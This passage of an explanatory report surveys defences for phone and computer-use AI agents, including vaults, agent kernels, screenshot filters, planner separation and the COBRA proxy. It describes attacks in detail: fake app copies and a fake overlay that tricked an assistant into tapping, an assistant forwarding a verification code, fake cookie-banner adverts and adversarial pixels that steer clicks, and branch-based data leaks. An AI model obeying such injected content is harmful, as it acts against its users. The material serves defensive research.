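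- Agent interfaces give the agent a compact description of each screen, virtual displays for background work, and a stream of notifications and other events.
- Secure information flow keeps private data out of the model's view.

The last of these is the closest match to the safeguards in this report. Suppose an agent has to pay for an order with a saved card:

1. AOHP stores the card number in a protected vault and gives the agent a placeholder, which reveals that the value is a payment card but not its digits.
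2. The agent asks AOHP to put the card into the payment field, using the placeholder.
3. A trusted component checks where the data would go and for what purpose, and asks the user for approval if the policy requires it.
4. That component fills in the real number. The agent never receives it.

AOHP also gives the number a label that stays with it through copies and changes, a technique called taint tracking. If the agent later tries to put the number in an email, AOHP can recognise where it came from and block the message or ask the user. Microsoft's sensitivity labels, by contrast, don't follow text that an agent retypes from a screenshot.

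The vault can compare, check and format values for the agent, so the model can do many tasks without seeing them. But a placeholder is less useful when the task depends on understanding the private text. For example, an agent can't suggest a good reply to a doctor's letter if AOHP hides the diagnosis.

### How the researchers tested AOHP

Zhao and colleagues compared AOHP with ordinary Android on 30 tasks, using the OpenClaw agent on both. The average completion rate, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 75.6% on AOHP and 54.4% on ordinary Android. The agent fully completed 20 tasks on AOHP and 13 on ordinary Android. On the 11 tasks it completed on both, AOHP cut the total time from 33.9 to 18.9 minutes and roughly halved the text the model had to process.

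The researchers designed the tasks around abilities that AOHP adds. One category requires the agent to react to notifications, which can disappear from an ordinary screen before the agent takes a screenshot. The results therefore show that the new interfaces help with the tasks they were built for, but the gain may be smaller on a typical user's requests.

The security test was much narrower. The researchers wrote a payment app, marked its sensitive fields and checked five behaviours:

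- Account, card, phone and transaction details appeared to the agent as placeholders.
- Ordinary buttons and files worked without extra approval.
- Transfers, payment confirmations and the sharing of sensitive files required the user's consent.
- AOHP refused requests that its policy didn't cover.
- Notifications about transactions also hid their sensitive details.

AOHP passed all five. This shows the mechanism works when an app's developer has described the data correctly, as the researchers had in their own app. For apps without such descriptions, AOHP uses rules to guess which content is sensitive, and the researchers don't report how often those rules miss sensitive content.

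Zhao and colleagues also don't report a separate test of screenshots. AOHP lets an agent fall back on the rendered screen when the structured description isn't enough, for example in an app that draws its own interface. If AOHP replaced a balance only in the description, the agent could still read the real balance on the screen, as with Klarna's account numbers. Zhao and colleagues list apps with custom rendering, and a more predictable fallback to the screen, as future work.

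### Why Aura removes the screenshot

Aura, the system that Zou and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by giving the main agent no screen to read. Their tests of Doubao explain why they consider screenshots a poor basis for an agent:

- When they asked the assistant to open WeChat or Gmail, it opened a fake copy of the app.
- When they asked it to forward a recent message, it passed a verification code to another contact.
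- A malicious app with accessibility access displayed a false "Network Lag" warning over Gmail, and the assistant tapped its "Refresh" button. The tap could have confirmed a subscription instead.

In the last attack, the warning appeared only on the assistant's virtual display, so someone using Gmail on the phone's own screen would not have seen it. This is a risk of background work in general. Computer Control's live view should reveal such a warning, but only if the user is watching.

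Aura divides the work among three components. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own agent, which carries out its part of the plan in a sandbox and receives only the information it needs. All messages between the agents pass through the Agent Kernel, a protected part of the operating system that enforces the rules.

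To order a taxi to a restaurant, for example, the system agent would ask the restaurant app's agent for the address and pass it to the taxi app's agent. Neither app's agent would see the user's messages or bank balance. The kernel makes four kinds of check along the way:

- **Identity.** Each agent has a signed digital card that identifies its developer, app and user. The card also contains a public key and the widest set of permissions the agent may ever request. A fake WeChat wouldn't have WeChat's card.
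- **Input.** App agents sign the information they return. The kernel verifies the signature, looks for private data and filters out text that resembles a prompt injection.
- **Planning.** The kernel tracks where information came from and compares the agents' actions with the user's request.
- **Actions.** The kernel stops high-impact actions for further checks and keeps a log that agents can't alter.

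The identity check is the strongest of these, because a forger would need the genuine app's key. The input check still depends partly on recognising harmful text. For example, a hotel app's agent could sign a genuine review that contains an injection, and the signature would prove only that the review came from the hotel app.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with Doubao on MobileSafetyBench, a benchmark of ordinary and risky phone tasks. Aura succeeded on 94.3% of low-risk tasks, compared with about 75% for Doubao. On high-risk tasks, 4.4% of attacks on Aura succeeded. The researchers give Doubao's rate as about 40% in one place and over 50% in another, but Aura's is much lower than either figure.

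Aura assumes that apps will cooperate, while the product it is compared with has to work with apps whose owners often don't want it there. Aura can't help with an app that has no agent. Zou and colleagues expect developers to supply one because apps would compete to fulfil users' requests and would keep control of their own data. That argument may persuade a taxi company, which earns money from each ride, more easily than a social network, which earns it from advertisements.

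### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

If the operating system decides what agents may do, its maker gains power over competing agents. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to limit such power by requiring the largest technology companies to let competitors work with their platforms. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not launch on iPhones and iPads in the European Union with iOS 27, and it blamed the DMA.

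*No Siri AI in EU* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's argument that regulators would make it give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device and let that system act without the user's continuing control. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

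The European Commission refused. It said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching Siri AI, and that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its duty to work with competitors.

Tsai thinks the real disagreement was about timing. Apple wanted to release its own assistant in return for a promise to open the system later, and the intermediary didn't yet exist. A Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had offered no concrete details of how the intermediary would work. Tsai also points out that people can already install email apps with AI that connect directly to their mail servers, which gives those apps more access than the Commission wants for assistants.

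Apple's security concern is still reasonable. A hijacked assistant with access to messages, photos and other apps could do a lot of damage, and more assistants would give attackers more software to target. But prompt injection threatens Siri AI too, so the concern supports strict rules for every assistant but doesn't show that Apple's should be the only one.

An intermediary can also limit the quality of a competitor's assistant. Kyle Howells, a developer quoted by Tsai, gives the example of asking for directions to the place where a friend suggested going swimming. To answer, the assistant has to search the user's messages. If Apple's software searches them and passes on only the result, the quality of the answer depends largely on Apple's model. If the competitor's assistant reads the messages itself, the intermediary protects much less.

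The fairest response is for a system maker to have its own assistant use the same interface as everyone else's, with the same dialogs, limits and logs. Apple would then have a reason to make the interface work well, and regulators could compare its assistant with others under the same conditions. Tsai doubts that an intermediary would succeed if Apple didn't rely on it too.

Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner held talks at the end of June, but Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU on 2 November.

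### Privileges for preloaded assistants

Android raises a similar problem because Computer Control is open only to preloaded assistants with certificates that the system recognises. An independent company's agent can't get a session to order a user's groceries, even with the user's consent.

Google has good reason to be strict, since a permission to see and operate other apps would be very useful to malware. But the restriction doesn't stop independent agents from operating phones. Zhang and colleagues describe accessibility services as the core infrastructure of modern mobile agents. An accessibility service can reach every app by default, without a list of six targets or a separate display. Users of independent agents therefore get less protection than Gemini users.

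Google could reduce this difference by approving agents individually instead of requiring manufacturers to install them. AppFunctions already has a list of approved agents, which the system can update without a new version of Android. Independent agents that passed a security review could get a session under the same limits as Gemini. Google would still decide which agents passed, so without published criteria and a way to appeal, the list would become another way to keep competitors out.

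### Agents outside the system

Mediation controls only the agents that use it. HIDAgent runs on a separate computer and never requests a session from Android, so Android cannot show the dialog, check the list of apps or record the task as an agent's work.

Mediation is still useful. Most people will use whatever assistant is easiest to set up, and limits on that assistant prevent many accidents even if a determined user can bypass them. System makers can also restrict the other software routes, as Apple is doing with the permissions in macOS 27.3.

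Signed identities like Aura's would help an app recognise agents that identify themselves. A bank could offer approved agents a function for checking a balance and refuse the same request from anyone without a valid signed identity. But the bank also has to keep its ordinary screens open for people, and an agent without a signed identity can use those screens and pose as the customer.

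## Filtering screenshots and separating planning from perception

Two kinds of remedy change the agent rather than the apps' screens. A filter can edit each screenshot before the model receives it, which limits what the company running the model learns about the user. A developer can also separate the planning model from the model that looks at the screen, which limits what an attacker's text or images can make the agent do.

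### How CAPED decides what to release

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob. On the way to the photo, the agent's screenshots may also capture recent chats, a medical document and pictures of the user's children. *CAPED*, the privacy filter for phone agents from June 2026, tries to release only what the task needs. It works out the needs once, in step 1, and repeats the other steps for every screenshot:

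1. A small language model on the user's side turns the request into a list of apps and subjects. "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes WhatsApp, Bob, person. CAPED also swaps names in the request for placeholders, so the remote model doesn't receive them.
2. CAPED looks up which app is open and applies a default. It shows everything in a settings screen, hides pictures in a gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a messaging app.
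3. Text recognition and a detector for interface elements divide the screenshot into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. CAPED compares the hidden pieces with the list. It reveals text that names the subject or is close to it in meaning. For a picture, a local vision model checks whether it shows the subject or is a navigation button.
5. CAPED covers everything still hidden with blue-grey boxes, puts the same placeholders over names in the visible text, and sends the result.

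If the agent tries to tap a covered area, CAPED can ask the user to reveal it for that one action. CAPED made only three such requests in the researchers' tests, and the software approved each one automatically, so the tests don't measure how often real users would face these requests or how carefully they would answer.

Step 2 relies mainly on Android's record of which app is in front and uses no pixels. CAPED also needs a rule for that app. The prototype treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public, because hiding unfamiliar screens would stop the agent from working. On a general benchmark, 45% of the recorded steps were on unrecognised screens. A user with a little-known therapy app would therefore get almost no protection in it.

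### What CAPED gains and costs

To measure leakage, the researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks. In one, the agent shops for sunglasses while the store recommends pregnancy products. GPT-5.4 then went through all the screenshots from each task and listed the planted facts it could find, leaving out any the task required. A leakage score of 1 means it found all of them. Facts about health, money or legal trouble count three times as much as a contact's name.

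| Method | Leakage in completed tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.766 | 24 of 28 |
| Replacing private text only | 0.752 | 24 of 28 |
| CAPED without the list of needs | 0.028 | 9 of 28 |
| CAPED without checks on single elements | 0.124 | 21 of 28 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 25 of 28 |

Replacing text barely helps because so much of the private information is in pictures and recommendations. CAPED without the list of needs has the best leakage score but is nearly useless, because it often hides the app the agent has to open.

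The gain was much smaller in real apps. In three mock apps, leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217, but in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos it fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. Leakage was higher for open-ended requests, at 0.614 compared with 0.191 for other tasks. To find "my latest receipt", for example, an agent has to browse, and CAPED can't identify in advance which items the agent will need.

The filter also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, a small open model called GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 tasks (66.4%) without CAPED and 64 (55.2%) with it. The researchers inspected the 19 tasks that succeeded only without the filter. They attributed six of the failures to faults in the test environment, and another six tasks succeeded or could recover when they investigated further. CAPED seems to have caused the remaining seven failures, usually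 by changing the screenshot enough that the agent took different steps, not by covering a button it needed.

### Finding private content and hiding it

CAPED starts from the type of app, but most filters start by looking for private items on the screen. GUIGuard-Bench (Wang et al., January 2026) found that current models are bad at this. The eight models it tested could usually tell that a phone screenshot contained something private, but they had much more trouble locating it.

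| What the model had to do | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the screenshot contains something private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Find the text and position of each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Also label its risk, its category and whether the task needs it | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A filter can work without labeling every item correctly, so the last row is stricter than it needs to be. But a filter does have to locate the private items, and the models missed almost half of them on phones and most of them on PCs, where screens are more crowded.

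Wang and colleagues also simulated nearly perfect detection by hiding the items that human annotators had marked. They used two models to try to recover the private items from the edited screenshots. Separately, a judge model scored from 0 to 4 how closely an agent's plan from the edited screenshots matched its plan from the originals, with 3 as the pass mark.

| Method | Items Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recover | Items Qwen3-VL failed to recover | Average plan score |
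|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.97 |
| Mosaic | 94.0% | 98.5% | 2.06 |
| Random blocks | 88.2% | 87.1% | 2.11 |
| Invented replacement text | 81.2% | 87.4% | 1.79 |

Most leaks with black boxes came from text that the annotators had overlooked. Invented text led to the worst plans and, by one of the two measures, the worst privacy. The plans may have been worse because a made-up name looks real, while a black box shows the model that something is missing. The averages combine models with very different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.83 overall, close to the pass mark, while the small agent model UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.55.

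Clicks also became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the right target in 96.5% of original phone screenshots but in only 70.6% of those with black boxes. In live tests with a local model doing the detection, task success fell moderately when only high-risk items were hidden and substantially when medium- and low-risk items were hidden as well.

### Placeholders that the phone can fill in

Some tasks need the private information. For example, an agent can't order a delivery if the filter has removed the address. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) proposes replacing such values with references that only the user's device can resolve. This is similar to AOHP's vault but applied to an ordinary screenshot.

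If one screen shows "5th Ave." and another shows "Apt. 24B", PrivacyGuard tries to recognise them as parts of the same address and gives both the same reference. To fill in a form's city field, the remote model can output `ADDR#2.CITY`, and the device types "New York". In 30 Android tasks that needed such references, two planning models completed 17 and 20, compared with 8 and 7 when the system reused a reference only for exactly matching text.

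PrivacyGuard also leaked 34% to 83% less than the closest earlier system, depending on the language and the model trying to recover the data. It still made detection errors on PrivScreen, an outside set of screenshots, where it completely covered 86% of private items and about 9% of what it flagged wasn't private. It handles text such as names, addresses and phone numbers, but not private photographs, so CAPED protects some things PrivacyGuard can't.

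A filter can also ask the user in unclear cases. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes a filter that chooses whether to allow information through, mask it or ask the user, based on the task, the recipient and rules that it updates from the user's feedback. It might show a phone number in one task and mask the same number in another.

### Who runs the filter

All these designs place the filter on the user's side. CAPED is meant to run on the phone, but in the tests it ran on the experiment's host computer, with a separate service for the larger models. It added about 2.3 seconds to each step and 5.7 seconds at the start of a task, and it might be slower on a phone. Yuan and Li ran their filter on a 2022 Xiaomi phone, though only for 16 tasks. Their filter is lighter because it detects private text with rules and word lists instead of a trained model.

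The user or the agent's developer has to install the filter. A bank can't require one before it displays a balance, and a friend whose messages appear in the screenshot can't require one either. The company that receives the filtered screenshots can still keep any information left in them because the task required it.

Filters of this kind aren't designed to stop prompt injection either. CAPED may cover an attacker's message by accident, but if the task is to read that message, CAPED will reveal it.

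### A planner that never sees the screen

An agent can read an attacker's message safely if the model that chooses the actions never receives it. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this separation for AI assistants in 2023, and a system called CaMeL later applied it to agents that work with text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer use in January:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of available functions, but no screenshot. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations the agent might encounter.
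2. An ordinary interpreter, which is not an AI model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information about the screen, a separate perception model supplies it. For example, it can describe the screen or give the coordinates of the search box. A further model call compares the description with a condition in the program, such as "a cookie banner is visible".
4. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch, and carries out the action written there.

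In one test, the agent had to browse a database of natural products. GPT-5's plan had separate branches for an open website, an empty browser tab and the desktop, because the agent's starting point was unknown. The plan also included a web search in case the site's own search failed, and several ways to close a cookie banner.

If a page contains the text "email this file to me", the perception model may repeat those words, but the planner has already written the program. The agent won't send an email unless the program includes a step that does so. This property, which security researchers call control-flow integrity, doesn't depend on any model recognising the attack.

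This approach requires much longer plans. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark of text tasks. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The planner also needed detailed instructions to observe the screen, verify its assumptions and only then act. The agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with these instructions, compared with 11 without them.

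The separation also has a privacy benefit. A small perception model can run on the user's computer while a commercial model plans, so the screenshots never leave the machine, though the planner still receives the user's request, including any names in it. Using a small model seems to reduce performance only slightly. With the same planning method, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 39 of those 60 tasks within five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.

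### What the OSWorld results mean

Foerster and colleagues report that their agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld and improves a small open model by up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts by the protected agent with one attempt by the ordinary agent.

| Perception model and tasks | Ordinary agent, one attempt | Protected agent, one attempt | Protected agent, several attempts |
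|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 109 tasks it solved by itself | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 339 tasks | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |

The 57% is 62 out of 109 tasks. On a single attempt, the protected agent solved only 28% of them. The comparison is unfair to the protected agent in one respect, because it leaves out any tasks that Claude failed and the protected agent might have solved.

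The 19% is a relative gain, from a score of 24.4% to 29.0%. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. On a single attempt, the small model did slightly worse with the protection than without it. Several attempts help a user only if something can pick out the successful one. Even then, a failed attempt may already have submitted a form or deleted a file.

The models are also from 2025, and Claude had only 15 steps per task. Newer models solve far more of OSWorld without the protection, but they may write better plans too. The choice of planner mattered a lot in these tests, with GPT-5 solving 12 of 17 tasks and the weakest planners solving 4.

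Better planning won't help when the steps are on the screen. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", the planner can't write the program without reading the email, and reading it would expose the planner to any text an attacker put in it. The long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 would also be hard to complete with a fixed plan, because a message may arrive halfway through and change what the agent has to do.

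### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still try to choose among the steps already there. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker deceives the perception model, and its wrong answer makes the program take a branch or make a click that suits the attacker.

Their main example uses cookie banners. Almost every plan for a web task includes a step that finds and closes one, so an attacker can buy an advert that looks like a cookie banner. The perception model returns the advert's coordinates, the interpreter clicks, and the browser opens the attacker's website. Many sites that host adverts check where the links lead, so the researchers first sent the agent to a harmless site with weaker checks, where a second fake banner led to the malicious page.

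They also built an attack with no text. They adjusted the pixels of a banner until UI-TARS chose a link to a particular drug when asked to find the natural products database, and said the drug was a natural product. The attack required access to the model's internal calculations, so it would be harder to carry out against a commercial model.

The plan limits how much damage these attacks can do. An attacker can't turn a request for a weather forecast into a bank transfer, because stealing money requires a plan that already includes a payment. It also requires at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as a false recipient field and a false confirmation button, whereas one wrong answer is enough to send an agent to the wrong website.

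The original CaMeL could label each piece of data with its source and refuse to send private data to the wrong person. Foerster and colleagues left this out because a click has no fixed meaning, so such a rule can't be applied to it. Data labels also miss information that leaks through which branch a plan takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a plan that sends "1" if a private answer is yes and "0" if it is no. Neither digit is labeled private, because the planner wrote both, but the recipient learns the answer from the digit it receives.

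### Checking a click against the DOM

The page's structure might reveal when a picture has deceived the perception model. Foerster and colleagues gave a second model the DOM, the proposed click and the instruction behind it, and asked it to flag any mismatch.

This can work for standard Google banner adverts. The advertiser supplies only an image and a link, and Google's code puts them inside a frame labelled "Advertisement". The advertiser can make the image look like a cookie banner but can't remove the label, so the checker can detect that the agent is about to click an advert.

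The check fails for HTML5 adverts, where the advertiser also supplies the markup. The checker received only the page's innermost elements, which contained the attacker's cookie frame instead of the "Advertisement" frame, so the DOM supported the false picture.

A second source is useful only if the attacker doesn't control it too. In the standard advert, the attacker creates the picture and Google writes the structure around it, but in the HTML5 advert the attacker creates both. A checker might do better with information that an advertiser can't write, such as the browser's record of which website each frame came from.

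The DOM also doesn't help when it is accurate but the perception model misreads the page. In the pixel attack, the agent clicks a real link to a real drug, so the DOM contains nothing suspicious. But in Xu's test with an invisible element, only the DOM could have revealed the attack.

Even where the method should work, it made many mistakes. The DOM check flagged six of ten attacks that used standard adverts. A second check, which used another model to compare the screenshot with the perception model's answer, flagged five of ten attacks that used HTML5 adverts. Of 17 harmless tasks, the DOM check wrongly flagged four and the second check three, mostly because they mistook genuine cookie banners for fakes. With both checks running, the agent processed more than six times as much text and image data as an unprotected one.

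One result suggests a simpler use of structure that needs no checker. Some plans searched only for elements that the page listed as buttons. This defeated the attack with standard adverts, because an advertiser who supplies only an image can't create a button.

### Limiting what each branch may do

Another approach is to let the perception model make mistakes but restrict their consequences. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) do this with COBRA, the system they present in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Before the agent opens any page, the planner writes the program, and another model call limits which websites each branch may contact and, where possible, which operations and values it may use. If the plan needs an important detail, such as an account number, that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.

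COBRA uses a proxy, a program between the browser and the internet, to check the web requests that clicks cause rather than the clicks themselves. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a £60 electricity bill, and a fake button starts a transfer to someone else. The click looks like any other on the screen, but the request contains the wrong recipient, so the proxy can block it. The proxy also checks calls that the agent makes directly to a website's tools.

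To check the recipient, COBRA needs a user-approved description of the site's operations. Without one, it can check only which website the request goes to, and the fraudulent transfer would pass because the request goes to the user's own bank. Few sites publish such descriptions for agents, so the researchers wrote a crawler that can draft them.

On 74 attacks that all three systems could run, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, 87.8% against the earlier CaMeL agent, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of its success on harmless tasks. The researchers designed this benchmark around COBRA's protections, which makes the perfect score less surprising. On four benchmarks by other groups, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

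COBRA's limits depend on the planner interpreting the request correctly. The proxy can't verify whether the perception model's answer was true, so an attacker can still trigger a payment that the plan allows under some condition. It also doesn't count requests, so it may let the same permitted payment through twice. A click that deletes a file on the user's computer sends no web request, so the proxy never checks it.
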